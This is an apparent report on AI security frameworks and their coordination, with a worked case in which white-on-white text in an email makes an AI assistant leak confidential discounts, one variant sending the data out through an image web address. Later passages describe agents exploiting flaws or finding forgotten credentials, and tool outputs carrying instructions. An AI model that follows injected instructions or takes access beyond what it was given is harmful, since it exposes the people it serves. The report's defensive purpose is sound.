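| | Supplier uses A | Supplier uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses A** | 6, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer uses B** | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |

If both use A and only the buyer switches to B, the buyer's payoff drops from 6 to 2. If only the supplier switches, its payoff drops from 5 to 2. Neither gains by switching alone, so both using A is an equilibrium. Both using B is an equilibrium for the same reason. Each side prefers a different equilibrium, so neither is better for both.

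Teams that have to guess each other's choice may easily end up with different practices. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random and picks its own favourite with probability 4/7. They then match only 24 times in 49, and each side's average payoff is about 3.7. Either side would do better by agreeing to the other's favourite, where its payoff would be 5.

A supplier also has many customers and would like one set of procedures for all of them. If a share *s* of its customers use A, the supplier's average payoff is 5*s* + 2(1 − *s*) from using A and 2*s* + 6(1 − *s*) from using B. A is better once *s* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. So a supplier that prefers B will keep it until A's share of its customers passes that threshold, then switch to A for all of them. This may be why a framework can spread slowly for years and then quickly.

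The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out to all of them. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Economists call such an option a focal point. Two teams can settle on a well-known framework in the same way, even if neither thinks it is the best one, as long as each expects the other to choose it.

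But focal points are weaker when the two sides prefer different options. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015), 288 students chose between slips of paper marked A and B, and were paid only if their choice matched a partner's. When a match paid both partners £5, 83% chose A, so two students picked at random would match about 72% of the time. When the letter they matched on determined which partner got £6 and which got £5, the rate fell to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Tripling the money raised the first figure to 96% but did not change the second. Parravano and Poulsen report a similar drop, from 64% to 46%, in an earlier experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*.

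Being well known therefore probably isn't enough to settle a choice between frameworks. But companies can talk and deal with each other repeatedly, unlike the students, who played once and couldn't talk. The simplest way for companies to settle on a framework is for one side to choose first. If the buyer writes its supplier questionnaire around framework A, the supplier can answer in those terms for a payoff of 5 or refuse for a payoff of 2. If the supplier is the stronger party, as large AI suppliers often are, it can publish one set of answers and leave its customers to adapt. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme gives suppliers a place to do this.

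### Common names for flaws: CVE

In 1998 a security team with two scanning tools couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. In *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, Martin, Christey and Baker list a dozen names that a dozen organisations used for one vulnerability in a web phone book program. One organisation called it "http_escshellcmd" and another "#180 HTTP server CGI example code compromises http server". MITRE, where the three worked, had run into the problem while choosing security tools for its own network.

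MITRE created Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw one identifier, such as CVE-1999-0067. When a scanner's report and a software maker's security notice use the same identifier, an administrator can match the flaw to its fix. Buyers can also use the identifiers to compare which flaws two scanners look for.

MITRE limited CVE to linking existing databases so that it wouldn't compete with commercial ones. A vendor could keep its preferred names and add the CVE identifier, which removed most of the conflict in the game above. MITRE also saved the organisations that contributed records some work by sending them a map from their entries to CVE's. It also told them about flaws their databases lacked.

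Many vendors were using CVE names little more than a year after the list's launch, long before a formal international recommendation endorsed it. MITRE launched the list in September 1999 with 321 entries, and competing companies staffed its stand at a security conference. By December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible, according to CVE's *History*. NIST recommended CVE to US agencies in 2002, and in June 2004 the US defence department's information systems agency required that certain purchases be limited to products that used CVE identifiers. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adopted CVE in a formal recommendation in 2011, twelve years after the launch.

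Agreeing on names still took much judgement. In 2000 ten organisations sent MITRE about 8,400 older records. Martin and colleagues report that 900 of these led to 563 proposed entries, and that MITRE rejected 2,500 as duplicates or as outside its definition. It set another 1,100 aside for study, many of them insecure configurations, which are hard to name because they depend on the system. Some AI weaknesses will be hard to number for the same reason. The harm from prompt injection, for example, depends on what the model can access.

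### Labels in security tools: ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that MITRE used as a model for ATLAS, names what intruders do rather than the flaws they exploit. Companies that sell detection software attach ATT&CK labels to their rules, and analysts receive alerts that are already labelled, so a team can start using the vocabulary just by buying the software.

MITRE opened ATT&CK to the public in 2015. In a 2020 survey of security professionals, 57% used it to judge how well their security products worked, according to Virkud, Inam and colleagues in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*. ATT&CK also made it easier to compare products. Every year since 2018, MITRE has imitated a known group of attackers and recorded which steps each product detected. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) explains that the results distinguish products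 that only logged a step from those that flagged it as malicious.

Many people use the same labels, but they don't always apply them in the same way. Virkud and colleagues compared the labels on rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, for which at least two of the products had rules. The labels matched completely for only one of these threats, and for 19 of them no two products shared a label.

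One of the threats was CVE-2021-4034, a flaw that lets an intruder gain higher privileges on a computer. All three vendors used that identifier, but they labelled the attack differently. Carbon Black labelled it as abuse of a mechanism for controlling privileges, while Splunk labelled it as exploitation to gain privileges. Elastic used Splunk's label and added another. Virkud and colleagues think both main labels are valid, because MITRE's descriptions of them are hard to tell apart.

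Another pair of rules detects almost identical uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic classifies the activity as controlling the victim's machine, and Splunk classifies it as stealing data. Two analysts with the same log could therefore report different motives, depending on which product their company had bought.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. A piece of malware does many things, and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its behaviour. The rules also date from October 2022, so the labels may have changed since. A MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be good. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch intruders, but inconsistent labels don't help anyone who wants to add up incidents from several companies or compare two suppliers' reports.

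Some techniques still overlap. In *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), several language models judged which techniques a set of network recordings covered. Twelve techniques, 17.6% of the list, were excluded from the analysis because the models' disagreements couldn't be reconciled. Language models aren't security analysts, but many of the disagreements concerned techniques that leave similar traces on a network, and a person would have trouble telling those apart too.

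The same problem can arise with AI frameworks. Suppose a hostile email makes an AI assistant forward a client's files to a stranger. Using OWASP's list for language model applications, one team could record this as prompt injection because of how the attack worked. Another could record it as sensitive information disclosure because of the damage, and a third as excessive agency because the assistant should never have been able to send mail. All three would be using the list correctly, but after a year of such incidents they would report different leading risks and probably spend their money differently. To find out how often this happens, somebody would have to give several teams the same incidents and compare their labels, as Virkud and colleagues did with products, rather than count the companies that use the list.

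### Audits and training: OWASP's web list

OWASP published its first list of the ten leading risks for web applications in 2003, and nobody had to follow it. Card companies, however, use contracts to require businesses that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS).

By July 2007 the payment standard required businesses to develop web applications according to secure coding guidelines "such as the Open Web Application Security Project guidelines". *Application Security*, a personal blog post (singhshardul, 2007), reproduces the wording. The standard also listed types of flaw developers had to prevent, including injection and broken access control. So OWASP's work went from a volunteer project to a contractual reference in at most about four years.

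The reference then reached individual developers through their employers' rules. Stanford University's *Software development secure coding guidelines and training policy* cites the payment standard and requires developers who work on the university's card services to take secure coding training every year. They must also submit a checklist showing that they know the techniques, and the policy lists OWASP as a source of professional guidelines. A developer there can end up following OWASP without anyone on the team having chosen it. In terms of the game, the card companies had made a mismatch so harmful to businesses that most no longer had a real choice.

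The web list gave audits a common subject matter, so an assessor could ask any two retailers how they prevented injection and expect both to understand the question. It did much less to settle how thorough the work should be. According to SC Magazine, the payment rules for web applications started out simple, roughly "test for the OWASP top 10", and then became controversial. Businesses could meet one of the later rules with a code review or a special firewall, and they argued about what counted as either. Passing the audit didn't guarantee safety either. Out-Law noted that Hannaford Bros., a supermarket chain, passed and then lost 4.2 million card numbers.

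### Reuse by regulators

A regulator can save years of drafting by adopting an existing text, and companies that already follow it then have less to change. Australia did this with its rules for smart devices, which took effect on 4 March 2026 and make security requirements based on ETSI's EN 303 645 mandatory, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). That standard developed from a voluntary British code of 2018, so the advice took more than seven years to become a legal duty in Australia.

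ETSI's AI standard, EN 304 223, has the same kind of origin, and several Australian government bodies are ETSI members, so it is a plausible candidate for similar treatment. But one set of rules fits most smart device makers because they sell much the same product to everyone. A regulator that adopted the AI standard would have to apply it to systems that differ far more in what they do and who controls them.

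### The AI Exchange's route into formal standards

The OWASP AI Exchange took a more direct route than the web list did when its founder, Rob van der Veer, joined the committees. According to the Exchange's website, the guide "shaped" both ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, the draft security standard for the AI Act.

Van der Veer first took part in JTC 21's cybersecurity working group as a representative of the Netherlands. He told OWASP's board that he had brought in material from a group of 35 experts, "free of copyright and attribution" (van der Veer, 2024, *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*). In January 2024 OWASP applied to become an official liaison organisation, and the European countries approved this in a six-week vote. OWASP could now see documents, contribute text and attend meetings for about $700 a year per working group.

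He gave the board two reasons for the change. OWASP's involvement had depended entirely on him, and some people in the European bodies hadn't always taken OWASP seriously because it isn't an official standards organisation. As a liaison, OWASP could submit the same material under its own name and send other people to the meetings. OWASP has since set up a working group for its liaison with ISO, and its *Shaping international security standards* (2026) invited new contributors to a session in June.

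So OWASP clearly had access, and van der Veer was also unusually well placed to influence the text. In *AI and OWASP*, his slides for a December 2024 talk, van der Veer (2024) describes himself as co-editor in the European working group and OWASP's liaison officer to it. DIN independently lists that group as responsible for prEN 18282, although its entry doesn't name the editors. Editors in JTC 21 propose the answers to comments, so a co-editor can have more influence than an ordinary member over what goes in.

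The claim that the Exchange shaped the two standards is harder to check. It comes from the Exchange, its founder and organisations that work with them. SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025), which repeats that the Exchange's content "feeds straight into" the standards, is itself an announcement of a partnership with the Exchange. Apparently nobody without a stake in the claim has confirmed it. The best independent evidence of the Exchange's influence is for a different standard, ETSI's, which cites the Exchange under most of its principles.

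Comparing the texts wouldn't settle where the material came from. prEN 18282 covers much the same attacks as the Exchange, but the AI Act names the main ones, so any drafter would have started from them. The draft takes its definition of data poisoning from the ballot version of ISO/IEC 27090, which shows that text moved between the two committees but not who wrote it first. The texts also don't name the source of material supplied without attribution.

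Timing is another reason for caution about OWASP's influence. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board in February 2025 that the working group had approved the AI Act standard and a consultation had begun, and that OWASP should prepare a press release for March. The drafting team began its rewrite later that year, after the Commission's review. Outsiders can't tell how much of OWASP's material survived without the committee's working drafts and comments. OWASP very probably contributed to both standards, but the claim that it shaped them still rests mostly on its own assessment.

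### Certificates and payment guidance in 2026

Training spreads a framework by making it the one people already know. In the game, the buyer preferred A because its staff knew A, so if most new recruits learn A, suppliers will come to prefer it too. SANS, a large provider of security training, said in July 2025 that it would add controls developed jointly with the AI Exchange to its courses, partly to give security teams a common language.

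On 3 September, the certification company EXIN launched an examination based on the AI Exchange (EXIN, 2026). Candidates for its AI Security Professional certificate need no previous qualification or experience. Van der Veer developed the course material, but EXIN states that OWASP doesn't endorse any certification provider. The launch shows that EXIN expects people to pay for proof that they know this framework. Showing that employers care about the certificate would require figures on certificate holders or job advertisements that ask for it.

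ISC2, the non-profit behind the long-established CISSP security qualification, is planning a more demanding examination. It announced the plan on 26 October and hopes to offer the certificate in the first quarter of 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Candidates will need four years of relevant paid work or certain existing ISC2 certificates. ISC2 surveyed 10,000 volunteers about the tasks their jobs involve and is looking for 3,000 people to take a trial version in December.

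ISC2 started from what practitioners say they do, while EXIN started from one guide. An examination built on a survey can draw on several frameworks, which suits people who move between employers but does less to make any one framework the obvious choice. The ISC2 examination's six subject areas include governance and ethics, so people who pass won't all be specialists in attacks on models. ISC2 says it will use the trial to test whether the examination measures competence reliably and fairly. Even a reliable examination mainly shows that candidates know the material, and two people who pass could still file the email incident above under different headings.

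The payment industry has also begun to address AI, this time without a mandate. On 8 October, the council that maintains the payment card standard published voluntary guidance on securing AI in payment environments. The council's official standards take precedence wherever the two differ (PCI SSC, 2026). The announcement names no outside AI framework, so it isn't evidence that the council has adopted OWASP's lists or any others. But a panel of senior assessors helped develop the guidance, and assessors who accept it may start asking about AI under the existing rules. Businesses would then face a common set of questions even before the council changed its requirements.

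## What happens when several frameworks are applied to one system?

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches internal documents and drafts replies for employees to send. A stranger emails to ask for a quotation and includes an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to find the discounts other customers get and add them to the reply. The assistant puts them at the bottom of a long draft, and an employee sends it without reading to the end. The company has leaked confidential information through indirect prompt injection.

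The attack may work even if the employee never presses "send". The attacker could use the hidden line to have the assistant add a picture to the draft, with the document's text in the picture's web address. When the employee opens the draft, the mail program may fetch the picture automatically, which sends the text to the attacker's server.

A security team that looks up this attack in six frameworks will find several names for it but much the same advice.

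### Where the attack appears in each framework

Prompt injection (LLM01) is the obvious entry in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, but four others also fit. LLM02, sensitive information disclosure, covers confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the list. LLM03, excessive agency, fits because the assistant could open documents it would never need to answer a stranger. LLM09, which covers weaknesses in the store that the application searches, fits if the search ignores document permissions. The picture trick belongs under LLM10, improper output handling. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition extended that entry to programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output.

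So half the list applies to one email, and a team could reasonably file the incident under any of the five entries.

MITRE ATLAS breaks the attack into steps. The first is the technique AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, which the independent mapping *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* pairs with OWASP's LLM01. A later step falls under the tactic of copying data out. NIST AI 100-2 has a specific entry for indirect prompt injection, narrowed further by the attacker's goal of extracting private information. The OWASP AI Exchange lists prompt injection under input threats, and its group of entries on extracting sensitive data may also fit.

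ETSI's standard lists duties and NIST's SP 800-53 lists controls, so neither has an entry for the attack. NIST hasn't published its overlay for generative AI, so a team that uses SP 800-53 has to pick the relevant controls itself. Reasonable choices include AC-06 (least privilege), SC-07(10) (preventing exfiltration) and SI-04 (system monitoring).

| Framework | Closest entry | Other entries that fit | What an entry describes | How it uses "risk" |
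|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | LLM01, prompt injection | LLM02, LLM03, LLM09, LLM10 | A kind of flaw or failure | A category on the list, with or without an attacker |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Techniques for copying data out | A step in an attack | Doesn't rate risk |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | None needed; the attacker's goal is a subdivision | A type of attack | Something each organisation decides how far to accept |
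| OWASP AI Exchange | Prompt injection | Sensitive data extraction | A threat, with its controls | The probability and impact of a threat |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | None for this attack | Principles on threat assessment, infrastructure, human responsibility, testing and monitoring | A duty | Something developers and operators assess and manage |
| NIST SP 800-53 | None for this attack | AC-06, SC-07(10), SI-04 | A control | The harm a breach would do decides the baseline |

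The first four frameworks each give prompt injection its own entry, but they are much less consistent about what a "risk" is. If a customer asks the company for its main AI risks, someone using the OWASP list may answer "LLM01", while someone using the AI Exchange will want to estimate how often such an email would succeed and how much damage it would do. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) even calls its own entries "risks" in one sentence and "vulnerabilities" in the next.

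The word "safety" causes similar confusion. In the EU's AI Act it refers to harm to people, so leaked discounts would not be a safety issue. Model developers also use the word for a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests. A supplier whose safety team deals with jailbreaks might therefore give that team the email, while the customer's safety officer would see no reason to be involved.

OWASP's 2026 edition gathers its mappings to nine other frameworks in one appendix and states the version of each, Invicti reports. But of the other five frameworks in the table, only ATLAS is among the nine. The company would have to find the matching entries in the other four itself or look for another mapping.

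The versions matter because OWASP renumbers its list. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, as Respan points out. If the company's supplier wrote "LLM06: fixed" in a questionnaire last year, a reader who checks the current list will think the supplier dealt with runaway costs, when it actually restricted what the assistant can do.

### The controls they share

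ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 mostly describe attacks, although both discuss countermeasures. The other four frameworks lead to much the same short list for the email assistant:

1. Restrict what the assistant can reach (LLM03; the AI Exchange's least model privilege; ETSI's access control; AC-06).
2. Have a person approve anything that leaves the company (LLM03; the AI Exchange's oversight; ETSI's principle on human responsibility).
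3. Check the assistant's output and close other ways out (LLM02 and LLM10; the AI Exchange's handling of sensitive output; SC-07(10)).
4. Record what the assistant does and watch for anything unusual (the AI Exchange's monitoring of use; ETSI's principle on monitoring; SI-04).

The first control probably helps the most. David C's rule for email from strangers was to give the model only the permissions its owner would give a stranger. When the assistant answers such an email, it should be able to search the public price list but not other customers' discounts. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists checking authorisation before retrieval among OWASP's recommended steps. The search system has to make that check, because the model may already be following the attacker's instructions and could leak any document it receives.

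Human approval doesn't always catch the problem, since the employee in the example did approve the draft. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives sending external email as an example of an action that needs human approval, but somebody who approves dozens of drafts a day will stop reading them closely. The mail system could help by showing which internal documents the draft drew on. A warning that a reply to a stranger contains text from "Customer discounts" is much harder to miss than a paragraph at the bottom of the draft. According to Respan, OWASP's entry on excessive agency also calls for ordinary code to recheck sensitive actions when the system carries them out, so the company doesn't have to rely on the employee alone.

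Approval also doesn't stop the picture from leaking the document, because the leak happens before anyone sends anything. The third control addresses this by requiring that the mail program not load outside pictures in drafts. A filter could also compare each draft with confidential documents, but an attacker can ask the assistant to translate or rephrase the text first.

Monitoring mainly helps after a leak. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording each call the system makes to a tool, with its arguments, the identity behind it and whether a person approved it. The company can use this record to look for other emails that triggered a search for discounts. Otherwise, it may learn about the leak from a customer and be unable to tell whether there were earlier ones.

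The four frameworks' agreement is limited evidence for these controls because the frameworks aren't fully independent. ETSI cites the AI Exchange under most of its principles, and both the Exchange and the Top 10 come from OWASP. The better reason to trust the list is that the first three controls work on the systems around the model, so they don't require the model to recognise an attack. In the 2026 edition, OWASP's project leads likewise advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled".

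Some other common recommendations are less useful here. SC Media reports that OWASP recommends filtering for suspicious keywords and attempts to override instructions, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises structuring prompts so that the model treats outside text as data. Both may stop crude attacks, but David C's objections still apply. Attackers can reword their instructions to get past the filters, and the model doesn't enforce the distinction between data and instructions.

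Rate limiting may not help much either. OWASP AI Exchange calculates that an attack needing 10,000 tries, at one a minute, takes about 167 hours, or a week. That delay helps against attackers who have to experiment on the company's own system, but the Exchange makes an exception for those who can use the same model or a similar one elsewhere. If the company bought its assistant from a supplier, an attacker may be able to buy it too, practise on that copy, and then send the company only one email.

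### Do the frameworks get in each other's way?

People who work on these frameworks complain that there are too many of them. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the training company SANS, says conflicting guidance has slowed defenders for two years. In SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), he adds that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. OWASP's *MOSAIC*, which outlines a project to coordinate the frameworks, describes teams that combine incompatible approaches, or give up on guidance and "rely on hope".

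If teams often give up, that is a serious failure. Each new framework also makes a buyer and its supplier less likely to pick the same one. But neither page counts the teams that gave up, and both come from organisations with a coordination project to promote.

The email example supports only part of the complaint. The frameworks label the attack differently, but a company that carefully followed any of the four control documents would take roughly the same measures against it. For this attack, the problem is mostly inconsistent terminology rather than contradictory advice. The advice may conflict for other attacks, especially where the remedy is a defence inside the model and researchers disagree about what works.

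Translating between frameworks still takes a lot of work. Suppose the assistant's supplier has three large customers. One asks how it addresses LLM01, another wants evidence for AC-06, and the third sends a questionnaire based on ETSI's principles. The supplier has to describe the same mailbox permissions three times, and somebody at each customer has to decide whether the description answers the question. A small company has to read enough of each framework to choose one before it protects anything.

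### Forty-five maps or ten links

A crosswalk saves some of this work by linking the entries of one framework to the matching entries of another. Linking every pair of *n* frameworks directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, which is 45 for ten frameworks. An eleventh framework would need ten more, and a new edition of any framework would mean checking every crosswalk that includes it.

Each framework can link once to a hub, a neutral list of topics, instead of to every other framework. For 25 frameworks, this takes 25 sets of links, whereas mapping every pair directly takes 300 crosswalks. Each additional framework needs only one more set of links to the hub.

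OpenCRE (CRE stands for Common Requirement Enumeration) is an open-source database that serves as a hub of this kind. Each topic has its own entry, separate from the wording of any one standard, and contributors link the matching section of each standard to it. A reader who starts from one standard can follow the links to the topic and from there to the other standards. When a standard changes, contributors only have to correct that standard's links.

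For example, the AI Exchange's control for monitoring links to an OpenCRE topic called "Monitor inference" (inference means using a trained model to produce answers). A team that knows only the Exchange can follow the link to find what other standards require. OpenCRE began with general software security, which is useful because many of the controls for an AI system are ordinary software security controls.

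Mapping frameworks through a hub still requires someone to judge whether two entries match. It also adds a step, so errors accumulate. If contributors get nine links in ten right, and their errors are independent, a two-link route through the hub is right about 81% of the time.

Partial matches are a more serious problem. OWASP's LLM01 covers both direct and indirect prompt injection, while NIST AI 100-2 lists the indirect form separately. If a hub had only one topic for prompt injection, a team that started from NIST's entry for the indirect form could arrive at a control against hostile users and wrongly conclude that it had dealt with malicious instructions in emails.

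OWASP AI Exchange sensibly adds a note on gaps to some of its links. It matches its monitoring control to two controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of general information security controls. According to the note, these cover the subject fully except for details on the patterns of AI attacks. It also matches the control to a clause in ISO/IEC 42001, but warns that the clause is very abstract. Without such notes, a company that had passed an audit of its ordinary logging could follow the link and mark AI monitoring as done, even though nobody was watching what the assistant searched for.

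OWASP now has a second map, a crosswalk that its GenAI Security Project released on 1 September 2026. It maps 51 entries from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 other frameworks, including ATLAS, the AI Act, and documents from NIST and ISO. Somebody has to check up to 1,275 combinations of entry and framework and keep them up to date. The crosswalk is large and useful, but it starts from OWASP's own lists, so it has no row for a topic they leave out. The two OWASP maps can also match the same entry to different controls, and a user who notices won't know which map is right.

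### MOSAIC

On 21 April 2026, several of the organisations that write these frameworks met in Arlington, near Washington, and agreed to coordinate their work under the name MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The OWASP AI Exchange convened the meeting, with SANS as co-host.

CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists eight charter members:

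- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning;
- the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security controls and recommended settings;
- the Cloud Security Alliance;
- CoSAI;
- NIST;
- the OWASP AI Exchange;
- the OWASP GenAI Security Project;
- SANS Institute.

OWASP therefore appears twice. MITRE, ETSI, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC don't appear at all. MOSAIC's founders publish four of the six frameworks in the email example.

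The members want to agree on definitions of basic terms, including safety, security and risk, and to tell each other what they are working on. CIS also promised clear best practices and help in applying them. The AI Exchange offered its map, a taxonomy built on OpenCRE, which was already available in a test version.

MOSAIC has little power over its members. According to MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization*, participants at the founding meeting decided to stay fully independent and preferred light coordination to more committees. That probably made it easier for NIST, a government agency, to work with an industry coalition. But it also means NIST can keep using its own definition of "risk" even if the group agrees on one.

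The members' commitment may also be weaker than the announcements suggest. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set 1 August 2026 as the target date for a charter, for the organisations to then approve at an institutional level, "in addition to the personal commitments already made". The April agreement was therefore apparently between the individuals present. Members also describe MOSAIC differently. CIS calls it a coalition, while van der Veer (2026), in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, told OWASP's board that it was a platform and "not a new identity".

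Van der Veer wrote to the board that, in the worst case, MOSAIC would produce a map of initiatives in a standard format and align a few of them on matters such as terminology. In the best case, many organisations would take a common position. He also asked the board to speed up approval of the project's online workspace because he didn't want another organisation to set one up first, and called this "OWASP's window of opportunity".

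So far the results are nearer his worst case. By early June, MOSAIC had a website, a workspace and a roadmap, but OWASP's page for the project listed no releases. The shared definitions and a common template for describing each initiative were still in progress. The group had chosen the identity of AI agents as its first joint topic, with NIST in charge. MOSAIC doesn't appear to have announced a finished charter or a set of definitions since. Some work has continued, since OWASP AI Exchange credits one of its contributors with substantial work on MOSAIC during 2026. The OWASP crosswalk did come out in September, but OWASP's announcement doesn't mention MOSAIC.

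Six months is a short time for organisations that took years to write their own documents. The first task they chose is also harder than it sounds, because each definition of "risk" in the table suits its own framework, and NIST would have to explain any change to agencies that have built procedures on the old definition.

OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us* describes Van der Veer as the founder of both the Exchange and OpenCRE. He also led the meeting that created MOSAIC while helping to edit the European draft standard. Holding these roles is efficient because he knows what each document contains. But a hub works only if the organisations that link to it trust it to be neutral, and some may hesitate to rely on one whose founder also runs one of the frameworks.

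### One standard, coordination or competition

In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, Elad Schulman calls for a single universal standard instead of coordination between frameworks. He wants it to include controls that auditors can check, independent certification and practical advice for businesses of every size. Without such a standard, he argues, groups within the same organisation may adopt different strategies, and a company that suffers a breach can't show it followed best practice because nobody has agreed what that is.

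Schulman is right that a map doesn't give companies a single target. If the company in the example could buy an assistant with a certificate that everybody recognised, its supplier would answer one questionnaire instead of three. Neither ETSI's standard nor ISO/IEC 27090 offers such a certificate.

His account of the obstacles is less convincing. He writes that such a standard is certainly possible and that the challenge is "simply in overcoming inertia", but inertia doesn't explain why drafters can't write a reliable pass mark for prompt injection. Part of the fragmentation he describes is a difference in purpose, because his examples of existing AI security standards include ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which are governance documents. A universal standard wouldn't replace ATLAS either, because an analyst investigating the email needs a catalogue of attackers' steps,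 while an auditor needs a list of requirements.

Coordination lets each of those documents keep its purpose. It also takes few resources, and a company can use a crosswalk today without waiting for a vote. But companies still have to choose among the standards. A small company that opens OpenCRE will learn that several standards cover monitoring, but not which one its customers will ask about or how much monitoring is enough. Because the members of MOSAIC can't overrule one another, they will find it easiest to agree on points where they already agreed.

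Organisations keep starting new frameworks, though few people argue for having competing ones. In August 2026 an alliance led by NVIDIA, with more than 120 member organisations, proposed a scheme for sharing reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The scheme might also publish tests and detection rules based on them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that existing reporting schemes don't fit these failures, because often there is nothing to patch and no identifier to publish. On 2 September, OWASP presented its crosswalk to 25 frameworks and a new Agent Control Standard in the same announcement.

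There is a good argument for having several frameworks while practice is young. When OWASP compiled its 2026 list, it gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and incident records one quarter. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone, so the email in the example would no longer have matched its most obvious entry. OWASP's weights are defensible, but so are others. A rival list that weighs the evidence differently lets readers see how much the ranking depends on the method, whereas most would take the order of a single official list as fact.

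But competition improves frameworks only if users can tell which ones work and abandon the rest. Contracts, training and software labels make switching expensive, so a weak framework can survive for years because it came first. The cost of comparing frameworks also falls on the companies that use them rather than the organisations that publish them.

Every side of the argument has commercial interests, so they don't settle it. Schulman runs Lasso Security, an AI security company, and a universal standard with mandatory audits would give customers a reason to buy products like his. A strategist at Fortra, another security vendor, argues instead that a single standard may never come and that organisations should start building adaptable security programmes now, which also suits a company that sells security. SANS, which helped found MOSAIC, sells training. Meta, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA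 are among the main sponsors of CoSAI, according to CoSAI's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026), so NVIDIA backs both a member of MOSAIC and a newer alliance outside it. OWASP's guidance is free, but the project has security vendors among its sponsors and publishes a directory of security products.

The three positions are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest, because each suits a different part of the problem. The frameworks already agree on the controls around the model, so a single standard could require those now, and certification could follow. Attack names need to be coordinated across frameworks, because analysts, auditors and suppliers will keep using different documents. Nobody yet knows which defences inside the model will last, so competing recommendations for them are probably worth the confusion they cause.

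## How well do standards and frameworks cover AI agents?

The email assistant in the last example could only write drafts. Suppose the company lets it send replies, order stock and pass parts of a job to other assistants. That makes it an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools with little human involvement.

Existing security standards cover an agent's access to other systems fairly well. They offer much less on whether the agent uses that access for the job it was given, or on what happens when one agent hands work to another. The main documents written for agents date from December 2025 or later. All are voluntary, and none is a formal standard.

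### What changes when a model can act

An agent works with authority that somebody has delegated to it. The control that applies, least privilege, assumes that someone can tell in advance what access a job requires and that whoever holds a permission will use it for that job. An employee who can issue refunds knows not to refund a customer who never asked, but nobody can assume the same of an agent, according to PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, an interview with a security company's chief executive. If an attacker manipulates the agent into issuing a refund, the refund system receives a permitted request from a valid account.

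Agents may also gain access that nobody meant to give them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that an agent with a broad instruction can try many routes to its goal, and may exploit flaws or find forgotten credentials. So restricting the agent's own account isn't enough if it can find old passwords elsewhere.

Authentication establishes which person or program is making a request. It assumes that each has its own credentials, but many people give agents their passwords. If an agent uses a purchasing manager's password to order ten thousand boxes, the log shows the order as the manager's. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system it works for. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also wants a trusted registry of agents, and wants any agent not in it to be denied access, according to *What the NSA Agentic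 AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's summary.

Such a registry is hard to keep up to date. Companies usually record when an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves, but a developer can create an agent in under a minute and delete it without telling anyone. Online shops have a harder problem because they don't control their customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer.

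Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside programs. A company can apply least privilege at this interface by blocking some tool calls, and it can log the rest. An opinion piece in SC Media calls the protocol "a gift" to security teams because it gives them one place to do both. But these controls rely on tools returning only data. A tool's answer may also contain instructions, which the agent could follow, so AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns of new openings for injection wherever agents connect to tools. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has published a taxonomy of threats to MCP and a paper on the identity problem, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

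People asked to approve risky tool calls become inattentive, just as they do when approving the assistant's drafts. NIST compares the problem to a known trick where attackers send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "allow". In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the head of technology at iProov, a biometrics company, says some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them. One remedy under development is a "flight plan", which lets a person approve a series of actions in advance.

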